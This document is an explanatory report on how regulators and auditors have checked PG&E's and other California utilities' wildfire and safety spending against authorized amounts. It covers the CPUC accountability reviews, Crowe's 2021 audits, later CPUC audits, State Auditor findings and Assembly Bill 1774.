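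Over the same period, PG&E overspent on routine emergency replacements, by about $220 million in 2024 alone. In Cal Advocates' view, PG&E neglected old wire, the wire failed, and customers paid for a more expensive emergency replacement. PG&E recorded 3,199 fallen wires in 2024, more than in 2012, when it started a program to reduce them.

The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The planned program replaces primary conductor, which carries power along the main lines, outside the high-threat fire districts. PG&E attributed the growth in emergency work to the smaller service wires that run to customers inside those districts. It had also changed its inspection rules and begun inspecting lines from the air, which would find more urgent repairs even if the wires were failing no faster. Some of the emergency money surely went to main-line wire that PG&E should have replaced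 earlier, but neither side said how much.

A stronger argument uses replacement rates instead of the emergency budget. PG&E's independent safety monitor, a consulting firm, calculated that the company would have to replace about 800 miles of conductor a year to meet its own target of a 100-year working life. PG&E was replacing an average of 442 miles a year across all its programs, including the wildfire work.

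### What the staff made of the 2024 report

In the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025), the Energy Division found that PG&E had spent $15.8 billion, which was $2.1 billion (15 percent) more than the authorized $13.7 billion.

This total includes all rate case spending, so it is not comparable with the one for 2014 and 2015. Spending to connect new customers to the electric system was $501 million over the authorized amount. Spending on company-wide items was $463 million over, mainly for employees' health, retirement and incentive programs, which the CPUC had cut in the rate decision. These two non-safety categories account for almost half of the excess.

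PG&E underspent on running and maintaining its gas system. It spent $26.9 million on leak surveys of local lines, 30 percent less than authorized, and $31.9 million on preventive maintenance, 38 percent less. In 2011 the CPUC had put this kind of work into a one-way account, but neither category is covered by the balancing accounts that the staff listed for gas distribution in 2024. The staff asked follow-up questions where PG&E's explanations seemed inadequate and analyzed ten programs in detail, but only two of these were for gas, and PG&E had overspent on both. The shortfalls may reflect cheaper methods or fewer surveys, and the review does not show which.

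#### Differences inside a category

Netting can also hide differences within a single line of the accounts. PG&E's expenses for routine electrical emergencies were $59 million below the authorized amount. Within that category, ordinary emergency work ran $49 million over. Patrols after PG&E's fast-acting safety settings cut the power to a line ran $109 million under, because there were fewer of these outages than PG&E had forecast when the settings were new. The patrol money sits in a one-way account, so PG&E must either use the unspent amount for other wildfire work or return it if total spending in the account stays below the cap.

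Other differences arose partly because PG&E had changed how it classified work. Spending on emergency preparedness appeared to be $155 million, or 79 percent, below the authorized amount. PG&E had forecast several wildfire activities in that category but later moved them to a new one, which had $97 million in spending and an authorized amount of zero. Spending on a program to protect exposed gas pipe from corrosion appeared to be thirty times over the authorized level. PG&E had completed 23 jobs instead of five, but 12 of the 23 counted as capital only because it had reduced the minimum length of recoated pipe for a capital job from 100 feet to 40.

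#### When the price per unit is wrong

PG&E spent $252 million on replacing worn overhead equipment, 74 percent more than authorized. The CPUC had assumed a cost of $7,415 per unit, based on data from 2016 through 2018, but the actual cost was $14,149. Dividing the totals by these unit costs gives about 17,800 units completed, roughly 9 percent fewer than the 19,500 assumed. PG&E's own forecast of $12,677 per unit, based on newer data, was much closer to the actual cost.

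The baseline for overhead equipment repairs has the same weakness. The CPUC had assumed $917 per repair, again using the older data that parties opposing PG&E's request had recommended, but the average repair cost $2,410. PG&E also completed more than twice as many repairs as assumed because it had promised in its wildfire plan to reduce the backlog. A low authorized cost per unit makes a utility's spending look generous compared with the authorized amount. In a program without a balancing account, it also gives managers a reason to complete fewer units.

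PG&E sometimes did safety work that the CPUC had declined to fund. It spent $22 million on devices that stop gas pressure from rising too high, although the commission had found that the benefits did not justify funding the program. PG&E considered excess pressure one of its highest safety risks. Because the authorized amount was zero, all $22 million simply counts as overspending in a yearly comparison.

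### What a finding of compliance certifies

PG&E stated that its 2023 report complied with the 2019 and 2022 decisions. The Energy Division tests such claims by checking whether the utility selected the right programs, filled in the required tables and explained the differences that crossed the limits. In a letter about the 2019 report, for example, CPUC staff asked PG&E to explain why some values differed between two sections.

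A report can comply even if the utility left most of a program undone, as long as it discloses and explains the shortfall. In the 2024 report, the staff found that PG&E had followed the rules for selecting programs but had applied several other rules too narrowly. It gave a completion status for only some of the programs that were underspent by more than the limit, although the rule covered all of them. It also applied the 5 percent test to the whole rate period instead of to each year. These reporting faults do not establish that any of the underlying decisions were unsafe.

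Compliance also does not mean that anyone has checked the figures against PG&E's ledgers. The staff used numbers that PG&E supplied, some of which the company corrected after the staff asked about them. Ava Community Energy, a public agency that buys power for customers on PG&E's lines and has an interest in lower rates, complains in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the CPUC does not regularly audit whether utilities spend money as authorized.

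The review has errors of its own. The staff repeated Cal Advocates' $101 million without noticing the missing year. Their overview puts gas expenses $314 million below the authorized amount, while an appendix based on figures that PG&E supplied later puts them $275 million below. They also attribute about $80,000 and $32,000 of a $168 million overspend to two major storms, but the amounts should almost certainly be about $80 million and $32 million. These errors don't change the broad picture, but they suggest that nobody was relying on the numbers to make a decision.

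The staff did press PG&E on conductor replacement. The company had first said that the money went to rebuilding lines in fire districts, then that it went mainly to emergency replacements, added capacity and poles. The staff asked how much went to each, but PG&E did not say. They wrote that without those amounts it was "impossible to verify" whether the underspending was prudent. They also asked when PG&E expected to finish the postponed work. PG&E declined to answer, citing the CPUC's 2022 refusal to require action plans. The staff replied that they had asked only for an estimated date, and they recommended that PG&E provide one.

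## What did the 2021 audits of wildfire spending find?

PG&E moved money from replacing old wire to work in high-threat fire districts. Customers may pay for that work twice if PG&E can also bill them for it separately, because their rates already included the money meant for replacing old wire.

This worry grew after the wildfires of 2017 and 2018. A new state law required electric utilities to write wildfire mitigation plans. It also let them record the extra cost of carrying out the plans in memorandum accounts. Crowe's *Performance Audit of Pacific Gas & Electric Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021), which an accounting firm prepared for the state, shows how PG&E's spending on local electricity lines changed, in millions of dollars:

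| Year | Expense: authorized | Expense: actual | Capital: authorized | Capital: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 595 | 510 | 1,662 | 1,508 |
| 2018 | 630 | 573 | 1,533 | 1,789 |
| 2019 | 659 | 821 | 1,493 | 1,933 |
| 2020 | 967 | 2,038 | 2,218 | 2,475 |

The authorized amounts are again imputed, this time by PG&E. The 2020 expense includes $619 million for balancing and memorandum accounts, a category with no authorized amount in the table. In September 2020, PG&E asked to recover $1.98 billion of wildfire and disaster costs that it had recorded from 2017 to 2019.

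### When is a cost incremental?

PG&E could recover the costs in its memorandum accounts only if they were incremental, meaning not already covered by rates. Suppose a utility's rates include $10 million to replace 1,000 poles. After a bad fire season, the utility replaces another 500 poles under a special program for $5 million and records the cost in a memorandum account. If it also replaced the original 1,000 poles, the $5 million is incremental. If it replaced only 500 of the original poles, it did $10 million of work in total but could collect $15 million.

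The answer is less obvious if the utility replaces all 1,500 poles but skips $5 million of cable repairs to pay for the extra ones in the hills. The extra work is incremental compared with the money for poles, but not compared with everything customers paid, because they also paid for the cable repairs that never happened.

In a 2020 settlement over earlier wildfires, PG&E had agreed not to recover about $1.85 billion of wildfire-related spending from customers, so it had to track those costs separately too. Its records had to show whether rates already covered each dollar, PG&E could claim it later, or shareholders had to absorb it.

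### How Crowe did the audits

The CPUC's Wildfire Safety Division hired Crowe in June 2020 to audit the six investor-owned electric utilities that had filed wildfire plans. A year later the division became a separate state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, which published the reports. Crowe followed the federal Government Auditing Standards, which require auditors to gather enough suitable evidence to support their conclusions. It had three objectives, which were to determine whether each utility:

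- followed the rate case rules when it spent money on wildfire work;
- included costs in its 2019 and 2020 wildfire plans that duplicated amounts already approved in a rate case;
- followed those plans when it spent money on activities that its rates already funded.

At PG&E, the auditors obtained a database of electric spending from January 2017 through September 2020, broken down by work order, and checked its totals against the company's financial reports and rate filings. They then made 80 random selections, half expense and half capital, which contained about 25,000 transactions. From these they chose 120 for detailed testing, partly by judgment to cover different kinds of cost, and further sampling within large orders brought the number to 143. For each, they requested records such as invoices and timesheets.

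The tested orders totaled $119 million, about 1 percent of the $11.6 billion of spending in the table above. The auditors chose the transactions partly by judgment, so an error rate in the sample would not have been a reliable estimate for the rest. Crowe identified the questioned costs by comparing account codes and forecasts. None of the eight findings concerns a missing invoice or a payment for work that nobody did.

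Crowe accepted the CPUC's rate decisions as given, gave no opinion on PG&E's internal controls as a whole, and did not test the company's written replies. In its detailed tests, Crowe checked whether the work took place where PG&E said it had, but not whether those places had the highest fire risk.

In the opening letter of its PG&E audit, Crowe wrote that the utility met the objective on following its wildfire plans but not the objectives on rate case rules and duplication. But Crowe's table of findings links all eight findings to duplication, four of them also to the plans, and none to the rate case rules. In Crowe's reports on two other utilities, both the letter and the table show problems with duplication and the plans, so Crowe probably confused the plans objective with the rate case objective in the PG&E letter.

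| Finding at PG&E | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overhead charged to wildfire accounts | $13.2 million questioned |
| Regular-time labor charged to wildfire accounts | $10.7 million questioned |
| Three kinds of capital work that rates already funded | $35.9 million questioned |
| Capital spending above the authorized amount | $799 million that PG&E might claim later |
| Tree work above the authorized amount | $699 million that PG&E might claim later |
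| Overlapping records of tree work | None |
| Wildfire plan categories that do not match rate case categories | None |
| Weak time reporting | None |

### The $59.8 million that Crowe questioned

The questioned costs equal about 3 percent of what PG&E asked to recover in September 2020. The overhead included vehicles, buildings, employee benefits and management, and the labor was wages for normal hours, not overtime. PG&E prepared its forecast for 2017 through 2019 in 2015, before wildfire plans existed. Crowe reasoned that the company would not have left part of its staff and overhead out of that forecast to make room for work it did not yet expect, so rates must already have covered these costs.

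PG&E answered that it forecasts volumes of work, not staff. Its 2017 rates paid for a certain number of repairs and inspections, whether employees or contractors did them, and the wildfire work was additional. In its view, the wildfire work caused the extra labor and overhead, so those costs should be counted as part of that work.

Suppose a line worker leaves ordinary maintenance for 100 hours to inspect equipment for fire hazards. If PG&E hires a contractor to do the maintenance, its total costs rise and the wildfire wages are incremental. If the maintenance waits, the wages are not incremental, because customers have already paid for those 100 hours. Some overhead may not be incremental either, since more inspections mean more driving but not necessarily more office space. Neither side showed whether the ordinary work got done or which overhead costs had risen. A utility has to show that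 the costs it claims are incremental, so Crowe was right to ask PG&E for a quantitative analysis. But the evidence did not justify Crowe's statement that none of these costs were incremental.

PG&E also relied on a review by Ernst & Young, which it had hired to examine its claim. The firm found that about $6.2 million lacked proper evidence, but concluded that the costs in the wildfire accounts were wholly incremental. It calculated that PG&E had spent about $2.2 billion more than its imputed amounts in 2019, including roughly $600 million outside the memorandum accounts. Crowe's appendix shows almost the same excess, $601 million, in the spending that PG&E charged to its 2019 rates. This is good evidence that PG&E did not underspend overall that year, but because the excess is a net figure, PG&E could still have been paid twice for a particular kind of work.

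#### Animals, poles and fuses

The largest questioned item was $21.7 million for work that included keeping animals away from electrical equipment in substations. The 2017 rates were based on PG&E protecting 30 substations a year for three years at $70,000 each, or $6.3 million in total. Crowe could identify only 22 sites where PG&E did this work between 2017 and 2020, at an average cost of $241,000 per site. In 2019, PG&E also recorded $9.4 million of similar work in a wildfire account, at about $411,000 per substation.

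PG&E had missed its target by a wide margin, but in dollars it had spent $5.3 million of the $6.3 million. By that measure, customers had paid in advance for at most about $1 million of the work in the wildfire account. (PG&E had also forecast animal protection under two other codes and recorded none there, but Crowe gives no amounts for them.) Most of the $21.7 million was therefore a possible cost overrun rather than a double payment. Crowe's recommendation would accordingly treat the cost like any other overrun on the 2017 rates, whereas a memorandum account would let PG&E pass it to customers.

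PG&E said the similar names were misleading. According to PG&E, the 2017 rates covered certain equipment at substations outside the high-threat fire districts. The work in the wildfire account resulted from new, stricter inspections inside those districts, it said, and also included replacing batteries, breakers and combustible stairs. If PG&E is right, Crowe's costs per substation are not comparable. PG&E did not explain why it had protected so few of the original 90 substations.

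Crowe questioned another $4.4 million for poles and $9.9 million for fuses and line sensors. Its appendix shows that from 2017 through 2019, PG&E spent $345 million more than authorized on poles from its ordinary rates, so unspent pole money probably couldn't have covered the wildfire poles. In the category that Crowe cites for fuses and sensors, however, PG&E spent $139 million less than authorized. The category includes other reliability work, so the shortfall doesn't prove that PG&E skipped fuses, but it is a better reason to suspect double payment than anything Crowe wrote about them. PG&E replied that it had greatly expanded a modest fuse program, and it listed the wildfire fuses under a different code from Crowe's.

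### The $1.5 billion that PG&E might claim later

From 2017 through 2020, PG&E charged $799 million more capital spending to its ordinary rates than the CPUC had authorized. Crowe worried that PG&E would later relabel the excess as wildfire spending and ask customers to pay for it separately, but it did not claim that PG&E had misspent the money. Much of the excess had little to do with wildfire plans. In the first three years, it included $129 million for connecting customers and $123 million for work that other parties had requested, although underspending elsewhere offset part of these amounts.

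PG&E replied that it tags each work order with the proceeding in which it will seek the money, and that it does not claim costs tagged for a rate case anywhere else. It would still ask to include the extra equipment in its rate base at the next rate case, as utilities normally do. Crowe accepted this answer.

PG&E also described a safeguard called "fill the bucket," which it had adopted for costs from 2020 onward. If rates include $10 million for an activity and PG&E charges only $7 million of costs against that amount, it subtracts the remaining $3 million from its claim for the same activity in a wildfire account, so a $5 million claim would become $2 million. This prevents double payment only where PG&E treats the ordinary work and the wildfire work as the same activity. But it had recorded animal protection under one code for its ordinary rates and another for its wildfire account, and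 insisted that the two were different work.

The other $699 million was spending on trees in 2020, when PG&E spent $1,247 million and the lowest authorized figure Crowe could find was $548 million. Double payment was not really the issue here either. In its rate decision for 2020, the CPUC had changed PG&E's one-way account for tree trimming into a two-way one, so the company could recover overspending. Spending above 120 percent of the authorized amount (about $658 million) requires a separate application and a review of whether it was reasonable. By that rule, roughly $590 million of the 2020 spending needed review.

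PG&E gave several reasons for the higher cost. It said a state law had raised tree workers' wages, increasing its labor costs by 49 percent. It also said it had paused routine trimming in 2019 to finish its enhanced program near power lines, then caught up in 2020, paying for the work by the hour. A reviewer would want to know whether customers had already paid for the postponed trimming through their 2019 rates.

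### Why the records made these questions hard to answer

#### Four versions of one number

Crowe found four different figures for the amount that the CPUC had authorized PG&E to spend on trees in 2020, ranging from $548 million to $1,236 million. PG&E had overspent by $699 million compared with the lowest figure and by $11 million compared with the highest.

PG&E did not explain the differences during the audit, but its written reply accounts for all four:

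| Figure | Where Crowe found it | PG&E's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $548 million | PG&E's yearly spending report | The amount the CPUC authorized |
| $607 million | PG&E's rate case testimony | The amount PG&E had requested |
| $867 million | Another table in the yearly report | A total that counts $319 million twice |
| $1,236 million | PG&E's answer to Crowe's data request | What PG&E actually spent |

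Crowe did not rebut PG&E's explanation, which is convincing and confirms the figure that produces the largest overspend. The most serious mistake was in the last row, where the auditors asked for the authorized amount and received the actual spending. Anyone who relied on that figure would have concluded that PG&E was almost exactly on budget.

PG&E's figures for actual spending also differed. Its yearly report gave $1,279 million, $31 million more than the total in the database it gave Crowe. The auditors also misstated PG&E's capital spending for 2017 through 2019. Their discussion gives $5.326 billion, but their table and the excess they calculated from it require $5.230 billion.

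#### Plans that do not match the accounts

PG&E's 2020 wildfire plan set aside $367 million for system hardening, which could include stronger poles, insulated wire and safer equipment. The figure combined expense and capital. In a rate case, PG&E forecasts poles, wire and equipment under separate work categories and splits expense from capital. An auditor checking whether rates already covered some of the poles would need to know how much of the $367 million was for poles, but the plan did not list that amount.

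The plans were also hard to compare with one another. In its first plan, PG&E estimated that its wildfire programs would cost between $1.69 billion and $2.31 billion in 2019. In the next plan, it reported preliminary actual spending of $1.09 billion for that year, under different headings. A reader can't tell from these totals whether PG&E did much less work than planned or just listed fewer programs.

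Crowe recommended that PG&E present its plans in the same detailed categories as its rate cases, with expense and capital listed separately, but acknowledged that regulators had never required this. PG&E said that its accounting system had developed around rate cases over decades, and that it had used assumptions and allocation methods to fit its programs into the state's template. The template changed the following year. Even the plan figures for money already spent were therefore partly estimates of how to divide the company's accounts.

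Crowe found the same mismatch at three other utilities in reports it published later that year, which suggests that it came from how the state designed the plans. This is probably the most useful finding, because regulators could fix the mismatch before the next audit by changing a form.

#### Who decides which account an hour belongs to?

A utility can match its categories perfectly and still charge work to the wrong one. PG&E employees enter an order number for each block of time they work, which determines whether the cost counts against existing rates or goes into an account whose balance customers may have to pay later. PG&E's time-reporting policy did not specify in enough detail who checks these choices or how. Crowe also learned that PG&E employees had identified ten cases of time-reporting fraud over the previous year. Crowe did not report how much money was involved or whether any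 of the cases concerned wildfire work.

PG&E paid its tree-trimming contractors through a separate system, which it had built because its normal process took too long. It had some difficulty producing supporting records from this system when the auditors asked for them. This was a serious weakness in a program that cost more than $1.2 billion in 2020 and relied heavily on contractors.

PG&E replied that supervisors review employees' hours and order numbers, and that it gives staff charging guidelines at least once a year. It said several teams check each contractor invoice, along with any timesheets, receipts and signed forms. Even so, it planned an internal review of its policies. Crowe did not test whether PG&E applied these controls, which are reasonable as described.

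PG&E also risked recording the same tree work twice, because it charged some work to orders covering a whole region and some to orders for a single site. PG&E acknowledged the risk and said it used site orders only for special cases, such as when it had to cut power to a line before trimming. Crowe found no duplicate charges.

### Why the other utilities' results were different

Crowe's *Performance Audit of Southern California Edison Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) found mainly that Edison postponed $700.4 million of work, almost all of it capital, that its 2018 through 2020 rates had funded. Edison spent the money on wildfire work and also recorded the cost of that work for later recovery. Crowe questioned no specific costs but recommended that Edison not recover the corresponding wildfire costs unless it could show that it had completed the postponed projects.

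Edison objected that the CPUC does not measure incremental cost that way. In an August 2021 ruling on Edison's claim for extra tree work during a drought, the CPUC had compared the cost with the money authorized for tree work alone. It rejected Cal Advocates' argument that the cost was not incremental because Edison's total operating expense was below the authorized amount. By the same rule, money saved on office buildings would not reduce a claim for insulated wire. The rule would also weaken PG&E's defense, which relied on overspending across the whole company.

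Edison also argued that the proposed remedy was out of proportion. With the 8 percent return and 3 percent depreciation used earlier, customers would have paid at most about $115 million by the end of 2020 on the $650 million of postponed capital. If the CPUC barred Edison from recovering the same amount in wildfire equipment costs, customers would get $650 million of equipment free. Edison had also refunded $21.6 million under a rule covering some of its replacement programs.

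The $700.4 million total was too high. It includes the full $58 million shortfall on a group of building projects, although only one of Edison's four reasons for the shortfall involved wildfire priorities. Another was that it could not find land for a service center in Santa Barbara. The total also includes $62 million for transmission work that Edison had delayed partly because a wildfire was burning nearby, which is different from moving money into fire prevention. If Crowe had accepted all of Edison's corrections, including an offset for overspending elsewhere, the total would have been about $296 million.

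Crowe kept the full amount, saying that Edison had not divided the shortfalls by cause. But it agreed with Edison's definition of incremental cost and did not dispute that the wildfire spending was reasonable. It blamed timing, because Edison's rate case had not anticipated the wildfire plans. The finding is best read as a warning about a gap in the CPUC's test that lets a utility postpone one kind of work, keep what customers pay for it until the next rate case, and still recover the full cost of another kind.

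Crowe's *Performance Audit of San Diego Gas & Electric Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) makes a similar argument with less evidence. In 2019 and 2020, the company spent $240 million less capital than authorized, and Crowe concluded that it had used the money for wildfire work. The finding does not name any postponed projects. San Diego Gas & Electric quoted the CPUC's 2011 decision that utilities may change their priorities, and said Crowe could not identify any tree work left undone. Crowe again conceded that the timing of the rate case was largely to blame.

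PacifiCorp, which serves a small part of California, met all three objectives. Crowe's *Performance Audit of PacifiCorp Wildfire Mitigation Plan Expenditures* (2021) contains only the finding about mismatched categories, which the auditors considered minor. PacifiCorp had planned $25.0 million of wildfire work for 2020 and spent $19.4 million, so it had far less money to sort between accounts. The CPUC also decided PacifiCorp's rate case in February 2020, a year after the company filed its first wildfire plan, whereas PG&E's 2019 rates were still based on 2014 costs.

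These results do not show which company spent money most carefully, because the auditors did not apply the same tests to each. Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had large capital shortfalls that could be set against their wildfire claims. PG&E had overspent its capital budget, so the auditors instead looked for duplication inside its wildfire accounts and questioned overhead and regular wages, which they did not question at the other two companies.

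## Who audits utility safety spending now, and what follows from a finding?

The CPUC hired Crowe for a single round of audits. Its own auditors have since examined several of PG&E's accounts, but they mostly test whether PG&E can document a cost and has recorded it in the right place. Nobody routinely checks the ledgers to see whether a utility did the safety work that its ordinary rates paid for. When the auditors find a problem, they recommend a correction. The utility loses money only if it withdraws the cost or the commissioners refuse to make customers pay for it.

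### Who can look at the books

Section 314 of the Public Utilities Code lets CPUC commissioners and employees inspect a utility's accounts and documents at any time, and lets authorized staff question its officers and employees under oath. Section 314.5 requires the CPUC to review or audit the books of every electricity and gas utility at least once every five years and to publish the results.

The CPUC can meet that duty by auditing a utility's balancing accounts every five years, without examining the money the utility collects through ordinary rates.

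The CPUC's Utility Audits Branch audits utility safety spending. Cal Advocates can also examine costs and contest them in CPUC proceedings, but it reviews only a small share of them. Huang and Quiroz (2026) report in *Evaluating the Drivers of PG&E Electricity Rate Growth* that in the 2021–22 fiscal year it reviewed 10 percent of PG&E's balancing accounts and 4 percent of the costs in such accounts. They took the figures from a report by the California State Auditor (2023), who concluded that Cal Advocates reviewed too few accounts to ensure that rate changes were justified. The auditor added in a fact sheet that Cal Advocates had no method for picking the riskiest accounts. Over the ten years to 2025–26, Cal Advocates' budgeted positions grew from 140 to 185, while the CPUC's positions for regulating utilities grew from about 350 to 900.

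The State Auditor checks the regulators. A legislative committee can direct the auditor to examine an agency, but neither the agency nor the utilities have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

### What the CPUC's auditors found at PG&E

In June 2023 PG&E asked to recover costs related to wildfires and gas safety. The commissioner assigned to the case ordered an audit of one part of the request, $238.1 million in 13 gas safety and electric modernization accounts. The results are in the CPUC's *Cost Recovery Application 23-06-008 Gas Safety and Electric Modernization Expenditures Performance Audit* (2024).

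The auditors sampled six of the accounts and tested $26 million, about 11 percent of what PG&E had recorded in them. They compared charges with invoices, contracts and payments. For some jobs they also looked at inspection logs, weld reports and photographs to confirm that the work had happened. In two accounts, they checked that PG&E had subtracted the amounts its rates already covered.

The largest error, $4.0 million, involved Line 132, the pipeline that ruptured in San Bruno. PG&E had inspected one stretch of it for the first time and reinspected the rest. Nobody disputed that the work had taken place, but PG&E charged all of it to an account that, according to the auditors, covered only repeat inspections. Of the 48 places where a contractor had worked on digs, 10 were first-time inspections.

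The auditors also objected to $468,789 that PG&E paid one contractor to keep its equipment waiting on site after someone else damaged a second contractor's tool. PG&E answered that such delays are an accepted risk of pipeline work and a legitimate cost. The auditors replied that customers should not have to bear every cost of a delay, and that PG&E should have tried to recover the money from whoever was responsible. They also objected to $40,032 for employees' lodging and tools, including $900 for a canceled stay. The auditors could not quantify a fourth error. PG&E had assumed that about $1 million of equipment would enter service in June 2023, but it entered service in October.

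The total adjustment was $4.5 million, or 1.9 percent of the $238.1 million. This is a minimum, because the auditors did not extrapolate from their sample. PG&E agreed to correct its request except for the contractor's waiting time, and it later took no corrective action on that item.

The CPUC's *Balancing Accounts Performance Audit* (2026), issued in June, covers PG&E's accounts for 2024. The auditors tested $167 million of the $1.3 billion of spending in 14 balancing accounts, or 13 percent. They visited some sites and used online maps to check that contractors had trimmed trees at 26 locations and installed solar panels on five apartment buildings. They reported four problems:

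| Problem | Amount |
|---|---|
| Year-end balances that did not match PG&E's own records | $3,301,435 |
| Interest that PG&E calculated incorrectly | $893,476 |
| Contractor payments without the agreed price lists to support them | $394,660 |
| Eight hours too many for a worker directing traffic | $2,200 |

The unsupported payments and the extra hours came to about a quarter of 1 percent of the spending tested. Most of the unsupported money, $372,275, came from the tree-trimming account. Crowe had also struggled to get records of PG&E's payments to tree contractors.

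The repetition of these errors matters more than the sums involved. The same auditors had reported all four kinds of error in April 2024, among nine findings about PG&E's 2021 accounts. In May 2024 PG&E filed a plan that it believed addressed all nine. Some of the repeated errors may date from the months before that plan, but PG&E prepared its inaccurate list of year-end balances afterward and did not correct the largest interest error, $800,497, until December 2025.

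PG&E disputed none of the four findings. The CPUC auditors told it to take $396,860 out of two accounts, train its staff and submit another plan within 45 days. They did not recommend a penalty.

### What these audits leave out

An auditor who checks documents can fail to notice that a utility skipped work. Suppose a utility collects $10 million for 1,000 inspections, completes 600 of them for $6 million and has a correct invoice for each. The auditor finds nothing wrong. If the utility collected the money through a one-way balancing account, the unspent $4 million still goes back to customers, but under ordinary rates the utility keeps it.

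Ava Community Energy, which buys power for customers in PG&E's territory, has complained that the CPUC does not regularly audit rate case spending. Its analysts Huang and Quiroz argue that without such audits, customers risk paying twice for the same work or paying for work that is never done.

The 2024 and 2026 audits support the complaint as it applies to ordinary rates, because both were limited to special accounts. CPUC staff review PG&E's yearly comparison of authorized and actual spending, which covers ordinary rates, but they rely on PG&E's own figures. The complaint would be too broad if it meant that nobody audits any rate case money, because the tree-trimming account that the auditors sampled in 2026 holds money approved in a rate case. They found nearly all of the spending they tested there properly documented.

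Huang and Quiroz also say that section 451.8 already requires these audits. That 2024 law requires the CPUC to review differences from the forecast after each rate case, but it does not mention an audit. The CPUC could arguably comply by reading what the utilities submit, since the California Public Utilities Code requires them to report authorized and actual amounts by work category in each rate case. A proper audit would have to check those reports against the ledgers and the work in the field.

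### The State Auditor's criticism in 2022

The California State Auditor's *Electrical System Safety* (March 2022) recommended that the CPUC have utilities' wildfire costs audited each time before approving their recovery. It also recommended that utilities supply detailed calculations if they claimed any of the money Crowe had questioned.

The CPUC agreed that it must not let utilities recover a cost twice. It pointed to its hearings, where a utility has to prove that its costs are reasonable and other parties can challenge them. It also promised to assess whether it needed more audits. The State Auditor replied that relying on others to raise questions was not a systematic way for the CPUC to do its job.

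The CPUC has since done part of this. Its audit branch examined Southern California Edison's wildfire costs for 2018 through 2022 in two reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 1774* (2026). The committee's staff also describe the July 2024 audit as covering PG&E's wildfire and gas safety costs. PG&E's application covered both, but the auditors examined only the gas safety and electric modernization accounts.

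#### Inspections without penalties

Much of the 2022 report concerns a different kind of audit, in which CPUC engineers check power lines, poles and utility records against safety rules. The CPUC's manual called for auditing each utility district this way every five years. From 2016 through 2020, the CPUC audited local lines in fewer than 70 percent of the districts. It missed parts of Butte, Tehama and Shasta counties, where major fires had burned. The manager in charge said that wildfire investigations had taken up her staff's time, but acknowledged that this work had shrunk since 2019.

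CPUC staff have had the power to fine utilities for electrical safety violations since 2014, but as of November 2021 they had never used it for a violation found in one of these audits. They did issue fines after accidents and fires. In 2021 the CPUC fined one utility $2.5 million for nearly 55,000 violations of a rule on pole inspections. A year earlier, a routine audit had found about 2,400 similar violations, but the CPUC issued no fine. A fine at the same rate per violation would have been about $110,000.

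The State Auditor acknowledged that fines after audits might be smaller, but argued that they would make utilities take the rules more seriously. The CPUC preferred to start with a notice that gives the utility a chance to fix the problem promptly. It said it would consider a schedule of penalties, which would require changing its rules. The State Auditor objected that the CPUC did not always inspect repairs or ask for evidence of them.

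#### Approving plans that lacked priorities

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approves the utilities' wildfire plans. The State Auditor concluded that the office had approved some plans even though the utilities had not shown that they would start with the most dangerous places. In 2020, for example, the office's predecessor conditionally approved PG&E's plan after finding that the company had not described where tree work was most necessary. A court-appointed monitor later reported that PG&E had done some of that work in relatively low-risk areas.

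In its 2021 plan, PG&E promised to strengthen 180 miles of line, including 144 in priority areas. By November it had completed 168 miles, but only 36.5 were in places with a high wildfire risk. The 144 and 36.5 figures are not exactly comparable, because priority areas could also include lines in burned areas under reconstruction and lines subject to frequent safety shutoffs. Still, PG&E had nearly met its total while doing little of the work where a fire was most likely. Comparing only total spending or total miles would not have revealed this failure.

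The office disagreed with several of the conclusions. It said it already had the authority it needed and had caused a "massive shift" in how utilities plan for safety. It also complained that about 30 percent of the draft it received for comment was blacked out. A 2025 law, SB 254, has since given the office nine months instead of three to review a plan, and requires utilities to estimate what each measure costs per fire avoided.

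### What happened to the costs that Crowe questioned?

The State Auditor wrote that Crowe's reports had raised questions about nearly $2.5 billion at the three largest utilities. Either rates had already covered the costs, or the utilities needed to provide more evidence that they had not. The report gives no breakdown, but these figures from Crowe's audits add up to almost exactly that amount:

| What Crowe reported | Amount |
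|---|---|
| PG&E costs that Crowe specifically questioned | $59.8 million |
| PG&E capital spending above the authorized amount | $799 million |
| PG&E tree work above the authorized amount | $699 million |
| Work that Southern California Edison postponed | $700.4 million |
| San Diego Gas & Electric capital spending below the authorized amount | $240 million |
| Total | $2,498 million |

About 60 percent of the total is money that PG&E spent beyond what the CPUC had authorized. Consumer Watchdog's *Assembly Kills Landmark Legislation Requiring Independent Audits of Utility Wildfire Spending* is therefore misleading when it treats the $2.5 billion as missing and claims that the utilities could not show they had spent it.

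The tree work is the easiest item to follow. Roughly $590 million of the 2020 spending required a separate application. According to Huang and Quiroz, PG&E filed one in September 2021 that included $591.7 million from the tree-trimming account. This is almost certainly the same money, and PG&E was using the procedure the CPUC had set up for it.

Crowe feared that PG&E would relabel the $799 million of extra capital spending as wildfire costs. Huang and Quiroz list four yearly applications from 2021 to 2024, which sought $4.9 billion for wildfire and disaster work in three accounts. None requested capital from the main wildfire balancing account, because PG&E had stayed below the threshold for a separate review. This is some evidence against Crowe's fear, but PG&E could have claimed capital costs through other accounts.

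It is less clear what happened to the $59.8 million. The CPUC's audit branch followed up on Crowe's eight findings in its April 2024 audit. In 2026 it decided that it did not need to return to them, and it did not report whether the commissioners had refused PG&E any of the money. Consumer Watchdog says the CPUC let the utilities keep the money Crowe had questioned, but it cites no decision. Neither source shows that the CPUC disallowed the costs, or that it approved them after testing PG&E's explanation.

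The rules have since become stricter. For 2023 through 2026, the CPUC turned PG&E's wildfire and tree-trimming balancing accounts into one-way accounts, so PG&E can no longer claim overspending through them. Under section 451.3, if an electric utility asks to recover a cost that the CPUC has already authorized, the CPUC may fine it up to three times the usual penalty.

### Assembly Bill 1774

In February 2026, Assembly Member Tasha Boerner introduced a bill that would have required outside audits of wildfire spending. The original version would have barred a utility from spending customers' money on new or ongoing wildfire programs until an auditor had examined the previous five years of spending. Committee staff warned that this could halt work in progress and that the bill's refunds might violate the ban on retroactive ratemaking. Boerner removed the spending restriction and the refunds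 in April.

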